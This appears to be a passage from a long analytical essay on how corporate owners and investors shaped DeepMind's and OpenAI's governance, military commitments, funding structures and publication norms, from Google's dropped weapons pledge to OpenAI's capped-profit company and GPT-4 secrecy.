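This embarrassed Google and may have made it less willing to finish the deal with DeepMind. But although it showed that choosing outsiders can start a fight, it gave little evidence of how they would behave once they had seats. It also came after the 2018 term sheet, and Pichai's objection about products was older than that. Distrust of independent directors probably strengthened a refusal that Google already had reasons to make.

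### The military ban

Google's public promises on military work were always narrower than what DeepMind's founders had asked for in 2014. In 2018, after staff protested a defense contract called Project Maven, Pichai published a list of AI applications that Google would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list covered weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, so Google could still do other military work.

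Google dropped this pledge on February 4, 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead, and called for companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together. Many people who worry about AI sincerely hold that view. But the post did not mention the deleted promises, and, as Fortune (2025) noted, the change came just weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

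In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The contract contained some restrictions, but Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called them "meaningless weasel words".

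The wording of the 2014 agreement is not public, so it is unclear whether this legally broke it. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Google could argue that Gemini is not the technology it bought in 2014. Even if that argument worked legally, it would not address the founders' aim, because they wanted to keep their work away from armies and their lab now builds Gemini. None of the founders has publicly tried to enforce the condition.

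Some staff tried to enforce it themselves. A group in London began seeking union recognition in May. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, left the same month after failing to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

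The departures continued into the autumn. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, described the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who objected to the current contracts rather than to a speculative AI apocalypse. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had left or were about to. The departures did not change the agreement. Nolan writes that the deal went largely unnoticed by many employees, and that most of the prominent researchers who left Google in 2026 had other reasons, such as the chance to own shares in a rival before it went public.

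No account describes Alphabet's investors asking for the Pentagon deal, so it is hard to blame them for it. Pressure from competitors and the government is a likelier cause. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Pentagon named Google on May 1 as one of eight companies with such agreements. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products, so Google could see the consequences of refusing. Having a rich corporate parent did not guarantee that a lab would keep its restrictions, while Anthropic kept its own despite depending on outside investors.

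The ban's failure also fits poorly with the crowding-out theory, which predicts that safety research will suffer before a simple ban does. DeepMind's ban ended while the lab still employed people to work on safety. Loss of control explains this better than loss of attention does. The ban ended because the people who had asked for it could no longer make the final decision.

### Hassabis's verdict on governance

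Hassabis eventually concluded that governance structures do not deliver safety. Mallaby's history partly supports him. The safety board argued about jobs and then stopped meeting, and Google's advisory council fell apart before its first session. But a board's effectiveness also depends on its members, and the people best qualified to serve on the safety board went on to fund a competitor.

DeepMind never had the structure that its founders spent four years asking for, so its history cannot show that such a structure fails. The safety board had no AGI to control. The health panel could inspect and publish but could not give orders, yet it still changed how DeepMind Health behaved until the owner stepped in. A board with a share of the votes and $15 billion of committed funding would have had more power than the panel, but it might still have failed, for instance if its independent members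 had sided with Alphabet whenever money was at stake.

Hassabis also had reasons to find this conclusion comfortable. He had lost the negotiation, and the 2023 merger then put him in charge of nearly all of Google's AI. If structures don't matter, safety depends on having a careful person like him near the top.

By 2026, Hassabis's seniority had not saved the weapons pledge, and he had defended its removal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and that after the deal Hassabis maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Turner objected to relying on personal trust when building such an important technology. He had just lost an argument, which may have biased his account, and Hassabis may believe that the deal fits the principles as he understands them. If so, staff who had trusted him to keep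 DeepMind out of military work had misjudged what he would accept, and they had no contract to rely on.

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and help influence what was to come. Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's California-based chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

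Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google denied that power was moving to its headquarters. Its spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. The engineers were anonymous and unhappy, and Google had good reason to reassure its remaining staff. But the reporting line is not in dispute, and it leaves DeepMind without its own chief executive to argue with Pichai. In 2018, the health panel had asked what promises would be worth if the managers who made them left. Personal influence is even more vulnerable to such departures than a public commitment, because a successor inherits nothing in writing.

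### How patient was Google?

Google had no deadline for selling DeepMind, so in one respect it was the funder that AGI founders had wanted. DeepMind's filings in Britain show that it used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses in the five years to 2024, and all its revenue in that period came from within Alphabet.

Hassabis used the freedom to let a project applying AI to financial trading fade away and to keep researchers working for years on predicting the shapes of proteins. They released the results to scientists for free, and the work won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Webmind's backers probably would not have paid for years of research to be given away in 2001.

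Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either OpenAI or DeepMind came close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two should then work together so that neither cut corners. Hassabis declined, preferring to go on alone. There is no sign that Google made him refuse. He wanted DeepMind to be free of Google partly because he thought he was the right person to develop AI safely, and that belief also made him reluctant to share control with anyone else.

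Google was patient with DeepMind until it needed the technology. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red". Within months it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and DeepMind became responsible for a product that had to compete every few weeks. Google later put tighter limits on which papers its researchers could publish. By the summer of 2026, the pressure at DeepMind resembled that at a startup racing to its next funding round. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, some engineers were working sixty-hour weeks, and Kavukcuoglu was telling staff that they must operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

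Alphabet's outside shareholders had limited influence on these decisions. Page and Brin held shares with extra votes that together gave them a majority, so no outside investor could have forced Google to reject Project Mario or to sign with the Pentagon. Shareholders did have some indirect influence, because executives had to justify large losses and had a search business to protect. But the reasons Google reportedly gave concerned its products and the money it had already spent. As DeepMind's owner, Google would probably have had much the same reasons if Alphabet had never gone public.

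Jeff Dean did think that being a public company made a difference. He left Google after 27 years, on the day Hassabis stepped aside, to start a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop with several colleagues. He told the *New York Times* that the new company might make decisions that were "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". Google will be one of its investors and will supply its computing power.

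## Why did OpenAI, founded as a charity, take on investors?

OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI without investors or a corporate parent, but took on investors after a little over three years. They announced OpenAI as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Greg Brockman was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, whom Google had hired along with Hinton, was research director. OpenAI (2015) said that research "free from financial obligations" could focus better on benefiting people. The founders had also concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, according to FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, a January 2026 order in a lawsuit that Musk later brought.

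Three weeks before the launch, Altman proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes his email. The launch announcement did not mention such a rule. The announcement, as reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), called for distributing AI as broadly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

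### The billion dollars

The announcement named nine funders, including Musk, Hoffman, Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, and said they had committed $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In an email that OpenAI (2024) released in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide.

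Donations through 2021 came to $133.2 million, about 13% of the pledges, according to tax filings cited by TechStory. Musk gave about $38 million, including $12.7 million in office rent. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash, while people named on the website had given nothing.

OpenAI also got cheap computing from companies that wanted publicity. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft. When Musk asked what had happened to Amazon, Altman complained about its terms, especially the marketing it wanted in return.

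Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker worried about advanced AI, wanted influence over safety at OpenAI. When OpenAI asked it to fund safety research, it proposed a grant of $30 million over three years that OpenAI could spend as it chose. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the money. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secure.

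Karnofsky had close personal ties to the organization he helped oversee. He lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. But the grant shows that a funder can press for more attention to safety, and that a donor can get a board seat without owning shares.

### Why the founders thought donations would run out

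In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train AI, within two months. Researchers had learned to link hundreds of chips to run one very large experiment. Before that, a small lab could compete with Google by choosing its experiments well, but now Google could run experiments that a small lab could not.

A month later Sutskever set out a budget. OpenAI would go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, for up to $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year, and would grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020. Donors could pay for that, but he also expected hardware spending to rise exponentially and thought building AGI might take nearly $10 billion of hardware in all.

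OpenAI was training software to play the video game Dota 2, and Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers. Microsoft's cloud executives refused because of the cost. OpenAI rented computing power from Google, the company it had set out to counterbalance.

Staff were the other expense. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. Unlike a startup, a nonprofit cannot offer employees shares. A nonprofit also has less to offer funders. In a talk published by the Stanford Technology Ventures Program (2024), an OpenAI speaker said that it is harder to persuade people to give money when they will never get any of it back.

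OpenAI's leaders turned to investors because they wanted to pay for much larger experiments later, not because OpenAI was about to run out of cash. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his notes that it could need at most $150 million in 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018, three months before OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, Altman told Musk that it had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively.

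At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, his lawyer pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion in donations. Altman replied that he could not have raised $200 billion that way, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Since $3 billion would cover twenty years of spending at $150 million a year, a lab operating at that scale might have relied on donations if it could have found them, but a lab trying to keep up with Google could not.

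### Musk's terms

By the summer of 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all favored some kind of for-profit company. In July, Brockman recorded Musk's view that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be right. After OpenAI's software beat top Dota players in August, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

The founders then negotiated for six weeks over who would control the new company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half the shares. He would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats between them. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He told jurors he had expected new investors to dilute his stake, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that Musk would not sign a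 contract making his control temporary. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he recalls the founders asking what would happen to the company if Musk died. Musk suggested he might pass control to his children.

On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman that the plan could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that Musk feared Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

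Two of OpenAI's founders admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their decisions. They had not objected to Musk's control sooner because they thought their shares would be good enough. Even before any outside investor had put in money, the expectation of owning shares had made them less careful about who would control AGI.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. He suspended his donations of $5 million a quarter but kept paying the rent. Altman testified that this left OpenAI with an "extremely short runway of cash". Hoffman covered salaries and other costs.

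Musk and OpenAI disagree about what he was trying to achieve. He told jurors that his co-founders should not "have me continue to fund a nonprofit and get rich off of that", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. On this account he was protecting a charity. But he had registered a for-profit company for OpenAI five days before the email. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), his representative then asked Brockman and Sutskever to give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for a time, and agree not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. Whatever his motive, Musk pressured OpenAI by threatening to withhold donations, much as a VC might threaten to skip the next round. OpenAI depended more on him than DeepMind had on Thiel, who had failed to get DeepMind to move to California.

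Brockman's private notes contain the most awkward evidence about the founders' motives. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that it would be a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit if they converted it three months later. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively. In longer passages that OpenAI has published, Brockman ranks a well-funded nonprofit second, behind a for-profit with suitable controls and ahead of quitting. He and Sutskever evidently wanted both to build safe AGI and to get rich, but the notes cover only a few months and can't show which goal they would have chosen if the two had conflicted sharply.

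### "Certain failure"

On January 31, 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw two remedies: greatly expanding OpenAI with far more donations, or greatly expanding AI research at Tesla, his car company. The next day or soon after, he forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI attach to Tesla "as its cash cow", and called it exactly right. OpenAI says this would have immediately given it a $1 billion budget.

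The founders refused the Tesla plan. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected in September that Tesla's duty to maximize its shareholders' returns did not match OpenAI's mission. The plan would have given OpenAI a corporate parent at a time when DeepMind's founders were trying to separate from theirs.

Replying to Musk's warning, Brockman said OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". He wanted more work on safety and added, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." But he reported that the people he and Sutskever had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

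Musk left the board in February. OpenAI (2018) attributed his departure to a possible conflict of interest with Tesla and named new donors, including Tallinn. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million that year but got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. In December Musk wrote that even several hundred million would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

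### How the capped-profit company worked

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner and controlled the business as a VC fund's managers control the fund. The investors and employees were limited partners. All the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property moved to the partnership.

The partnership's first legal duty was to OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. OpenAI (2019) wrote that every investor and employee had to sign an agreement accepting that the Charter came before their financial interests. For instance, OpenAI said that to avoid a dangerous race, it would merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing.

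The nonprofit's board would decide what the Charter required. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with investors' interests, including decisions about payouts. The investment papers opened with a warning in a large purple box. When a company later replaced the partnership, its version of the warning advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knows what role money will play after AGI.

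These terms made it hard for investors to sue the board for neglecting profit, but they gave outsiders much less power to make the board follow the Charter. Musk sued as a donor, and a federal judge let the case go to trial, but she dismissed his claims after a jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later investors to accept lower ones.

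Few investments reach such a cap. A hundredfold gain over ten years is a return of about 58% a year. DeepMind's early backers made about fifty times their money, so the cap would not have cost them anything. TechCrunch reported worries at the time that OpenAI would become no different from other AI startups. Below the cap, an investor gained as much from each extra dollar of profit as in any other company, and had the same reasons to want growth. The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, but it did not slow the company down or make it more careful before then.

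The first investors included Hoffman's charitable foundation and the VC firm Khosla Ventures. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘He wanted to be CEO’* that the firm's founder, Vinod Khosla, traced his investment to Musk's failed bid for control. OpenAI called its investors "mission-aligned", and its directors included Hoffman and Karnofsky. The company still said it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI.

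### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft had been a reluctant funder. In early 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". When Altman described plans for a commercial venture that March, Scott wondered whether the big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that others could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

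Fear of falling behind Google changed his mind. In a June 2019 email, Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far Microsoft trailed Google in training AI models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted the deal. Gates preferred to build the technology in-house.

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019. It received:

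- a right to profits of up to $20 billion, or twenty times its money;
- the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing;
- an exclusive license to sell one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source;
- an effective veto over major decisions, including mergers, payouts and changes to the company's structure.

Limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money had to approve such decisions, which gave Microsoft a veto because it had supplied 85%. That share implies that the other limited partners had together put in less than $180 million. Microsoft could now block a merger, although four months earlier OpenAI had said it would merge with another lab for safety's sake even if investors lost everything. The Charter was supposed to take precedence, so OpenAI might have argued that Microsoft could not use its veto against the mission, but it is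 unclear which term would have prevailed.

Brockman saw no contradiction between the deal and OpenAI's founding aims. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that it would refuse a license contrary to its mission. Microsoft would be the preferred partner only for technology short of AGI.

Hood wrote to colleagues that the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling cloud computing if OpenAI succeeded, and the cap did not apply to that income.

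Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, with a lower cap on its return of $12 billion, or six times its money. During the negotiations, Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 show that it was aiming for a $92 billion return. That equals the combined caps on its 2019, 2021 and 2023 investments, so Microsoft was planning to earn the maximum allowed.

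In 2019, OpenAI said that it would not focus on products. By 2022, investment had plainly changed its priorities. Mira Murati, then a vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most often that year was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had called the target important for keeping Microsoft's investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales team to meet it. Musk's lawyers chose which documents to file, so the record may overstate how much Microsoft mattered. Still, Murati's notes from the time, backed by her sworn testimony, are the clearest evidence in this history that an investor's expectations changed what an AGI lab worked towards.

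### The departures to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, by then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. He founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. Press accounts often say they left because OpenAI had become too commercial or because of the Microsoft deal.

Amodei rejected both explanations in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said he had worked on commercializing GPT-3 himself, the language model OpenAI began selling access to in 2020. He disagreed about how to do such things, and whether the people in charge could be trusted to do them carefully. He thought it was more productive to leave with people he trusted than to keep arguing against someone else's vision.

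By the time of the interview, Amodei ran a company that depended on billions from Amazon and Google, so he had reason not to blame commercial money. But the group had founded Anthropic as a for-profit company and sought investors from its first year, which supports his account. If they had thought investors were the problem, they would probably have started another nonprofit. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, so the founders at least began with an investor who shared their fears.

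## Did investors change what AGI companies published?

In 2015 OpenAI promised to encourage its researchers to publish. By 2023 it would not even disclose the size of its main model. Investors were part of the reason, since Microsoft's contract restricted the release of one model and OpenAI needed models it could sell. But one of OpenAI's founders had argued for secrecy on safety grounds three years before the company had any investors, and DeepMind published widely for years under a corporate owner.

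A lab's publication norm is its usual practice on which papers, code, model weights and technical details it makes public, and when. A lab may withhold research to protect a trade secret, to prevent misuse, or for both reasons at once. Both often apply to the same information, such as how to train a powerful model, so the lab's public explanation settles little. Other evidence can help:

- **What the lab withholds.** Safety is a plausible reason to hide a method for building something dangerous, but a poor reason to hide the flaws of a product already on sale.
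- **Who still gets access.** A cautious lab should let independent safety researchers in early, while a lab protecting its revenue will put customers first.
- **What secrecy costs the lab.** A lab that loses money or collaborators by keeping a secret is probably worried about safety. One that profits from the secret may or may not be.
- **What its leaders admit.** Private emails, and statements that make the company look worse, deserve more weight than press releases.

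### How funders affect publication in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem with far larger samples than AGI companies can provide. In 1997 David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists. According to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, 20% had delayed publishing by more than six months, and 28% of those had done so to slow the spread of unwelcome results. This last group was about 6% of everyone surveyed, and it includes scientists who censored themselves as well as those whose sponsors made them wait. Most American and Canadian research universities now limit such delays, usually to less than six months, and allow them only to protect a sponsor's confidential information or prepare a patent application.

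Those limits still let sponsors delay publication. In *How Do Scientists Define Openness?*, a researcher describes industrial partners who typically take 30 to 60 days to check a paper for anything that might reveal their secrets, and who also have "delaying tactics".

Industry-funded studies also tend to appear later. *Public availability of results of observational studies evaluating an intervention* followed 489 registered studies and found that 13.2% of those with industry funding had published results within two years, compared with 38.7% of the rest. In *Noncompletion and nonpublication of trials studying rare diseases*, 74.3% of industry-funded trials were still unpublished after two years, compared with 58.8% of academic trials and 31.2% of government trials. But there were only 16 government trials, and their difference from industry trials was no longer statistically significant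 after correction for multiple comparisons.

*Missing trial results*, which covers dialysis in children, is one exception to the pattern. It found that studies with some industry funding were more likely to be published within two years, and that funding made no difference after five years. None of these papers could assign funders at random, so part of the gap in publication may come from the kinds of research that companies pay for. The papers make it plausible that commercial money delays publication, but they can't show how much it delayed it at any AGI company.

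### Webmind published its ideas and sold its software

Webmind kept almost none of its theory secret. Goertzel's *WebMind*, an undated white paper from the company's early years, describes how nodes, links and mobile agents would represent knowledge and how the system would spread across many computers. Goertzel had already set out the underlying theory of mind in four technical books.

The white paper also advertised Webmind's trading software. It reported that adding news text to the software raised its rate of correct predictions about the direction of the Dow Jones index from 63.5% to 90%, and its simulated yearly profit from 63.8% to 172.3%. A reader would have needed the software, which Webmind wanted to sell, to check those figures.

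Publishing the theory did Webmind little harm and may have helped it raise money. After the company failed, Goertzel described the AI Engine's design in more detail while he looked for new backers. Safety had no visible role in the publishing or the fundraising.

Private money could free researchers from the pressures of academic publishing. In his April 2001 essay, Goertzel cited Peter Voss's rough estimate that 80% of the AI researchers who wanted to work on general intelligence moved to other subjects because of the biases of journals and grant-givers.

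### DeepMind tightened its rules when competition grew

Google's purchase did not stop DeepMind from publishing. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's money with letting the lab's scientists do open-ended research without worrying as much about revenue. The scientists published the results, including their work on protein structure.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported the accounts of seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, and that the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about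 generative AI. Researchers also found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

These rules look mostly like trade secrecy, because a dangerous technique is usually still dangerous after six months, while a commercial lead may well be worth less by then. A short embargo can be justified on safety grounds if it gives engineers time to fix a flaw. Blocking papers about product weaknesses for longer than that would make safety worse, because customers and outside researchers would know less about what can go wrong.

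Hassabis had a safety argument for secrecy long before this. On January 2, 2016, he emailed Musk that there were many good arguments that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous", according to court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). DeepMind still kept publishing for years. Google owned the lab throughout, so ownership alone cannot explain why the rules tightened. The main change was that Google now needed DeepMind's research for a product that had to compete with ChatGPT.

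Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose company Iris.ai develops AI for scientific work, doubted that DeepMind would release something like its protein research as readily under the new rules. But Google still releases the weights of its Gemma models, the latest of which come from the same research as Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*.

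Google may have lost some staff because of the restrictions. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI researchers and engineers, showing that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve of them for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 only about two. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made the lab less attractive. The rules were probably not the main cause, since rivals were also offering large sums and shares that were not yet publicly traded. Also, 14% of the people who left in the latest year went to OpenAI, which was not known for openness by then.

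### OpenAI's founders expected to publish less

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. According to Fortune (2015), the founders wanted to avoid having commercial interests guide their research. Researchers with close ties to companies often published too, but those interests ultimately guided what they worked on.

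Three weeks later, Hassabis emailed a link to a blog post that questioned whether AI should be open. The post considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable very quickly. Sutskever summarized the worry for his co-founders, saying that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware build the unsafe kind.

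Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, "but it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup."

OpenAI therefore did not invent its safety argument to please investors. But Sutskever also wrote in his email that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". He saw openness partly as a way to attract staff, while the public announcement presented it as a benefit to the world. OpenAI quoted the email in the main text of its 2024 reply to Musk but stopped just before the remark about recruitment.

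In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a milder version of the argument public. It was still publishing most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The Charter did not give competition as a reason to publish less. OpenAI had no investors when it adopted the Charter, although its leaders had already spent months discussing a for-profit company.

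### GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on this expectation on February 14, 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI published a paper and a model less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the work.

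OpenAI then used a staged release, publishing larger versions over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports what they learned. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest. A center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

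The full release of GPT-2 doesn't fit well with the idea that OpenAI was saving the model for investors, even though OpenAI announced its for-profit arm less than four weeks after GPT-2. OpenAI gave away the full model in November 2019, four months after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Others had released larger models by then, so little commercial value was left to protect, but a company that wanted to sell GPT-2 could have tried earlier.

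The publicity from withholding its full language model may also have helped OpenAI, which was about to look for investors, although nothing shows that the company planned it. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to release the model, describes a flurry of media coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that AI researchers had to consider how people might misuse what they released.

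In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but he credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively more capable systems so that society can adapt to each. GPT-2 is still the clearest case of OpenAI withholding a model mainly for safety, even if the company overestimated the danger.

### Selling access to GPT-3

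In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to its next model, GPT-3, through an API, which let approved customers send text to the model and receive its output without getting the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the model openly: revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work; GPT-3 was too expensive for most smaller organizations to run themselves; and controlling access would make it easier to respond to misuse.

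The safety reason was good, because a lab can cut off an abusive customer but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. OpenAI also reviewed each customer's application before it could go live. Weights can leak despite a careful release plan. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, which leaked after 12 days.

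But OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons, and its choices about who got access are less reassuring. At first, it let in only a very limited number of outside researchers to study misuse, although its academic program had tens of thousands of applicants. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. The two decisions are consistent if controlled access is safer, but they also suited a company that needed income.

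Microsoft's 2019 contract barred OpenAI from making one model open source for a year, which is more direct evidence of investor influence. There is no documented case of an investor in another AGI company restricting publication so explicitly. The effect may still have been small, since OpenAI might have kept the model closed anyway.

### GPT-4 and the reasons for secrecy

OpenAI stopped explaining how it had built its main model when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's scores on dozens of exams but left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used, the training method and how OpenAI had put together the data. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons for leaving these details out.

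Sutskever told reporters that competition was a bigger reason for the secrecy than safety. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, reports him saying that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, quotes him saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more dangerous. These remarks are convincing because safety would have been the more flattering explanation.

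He also said of OpenAI's earlier support for openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AGI was a bad idea if it was going to be extremely powerful. He had made much the same argument in 2016, so by 2023 OpenAI was partly carrying out a plan it had never properly explained to the public.

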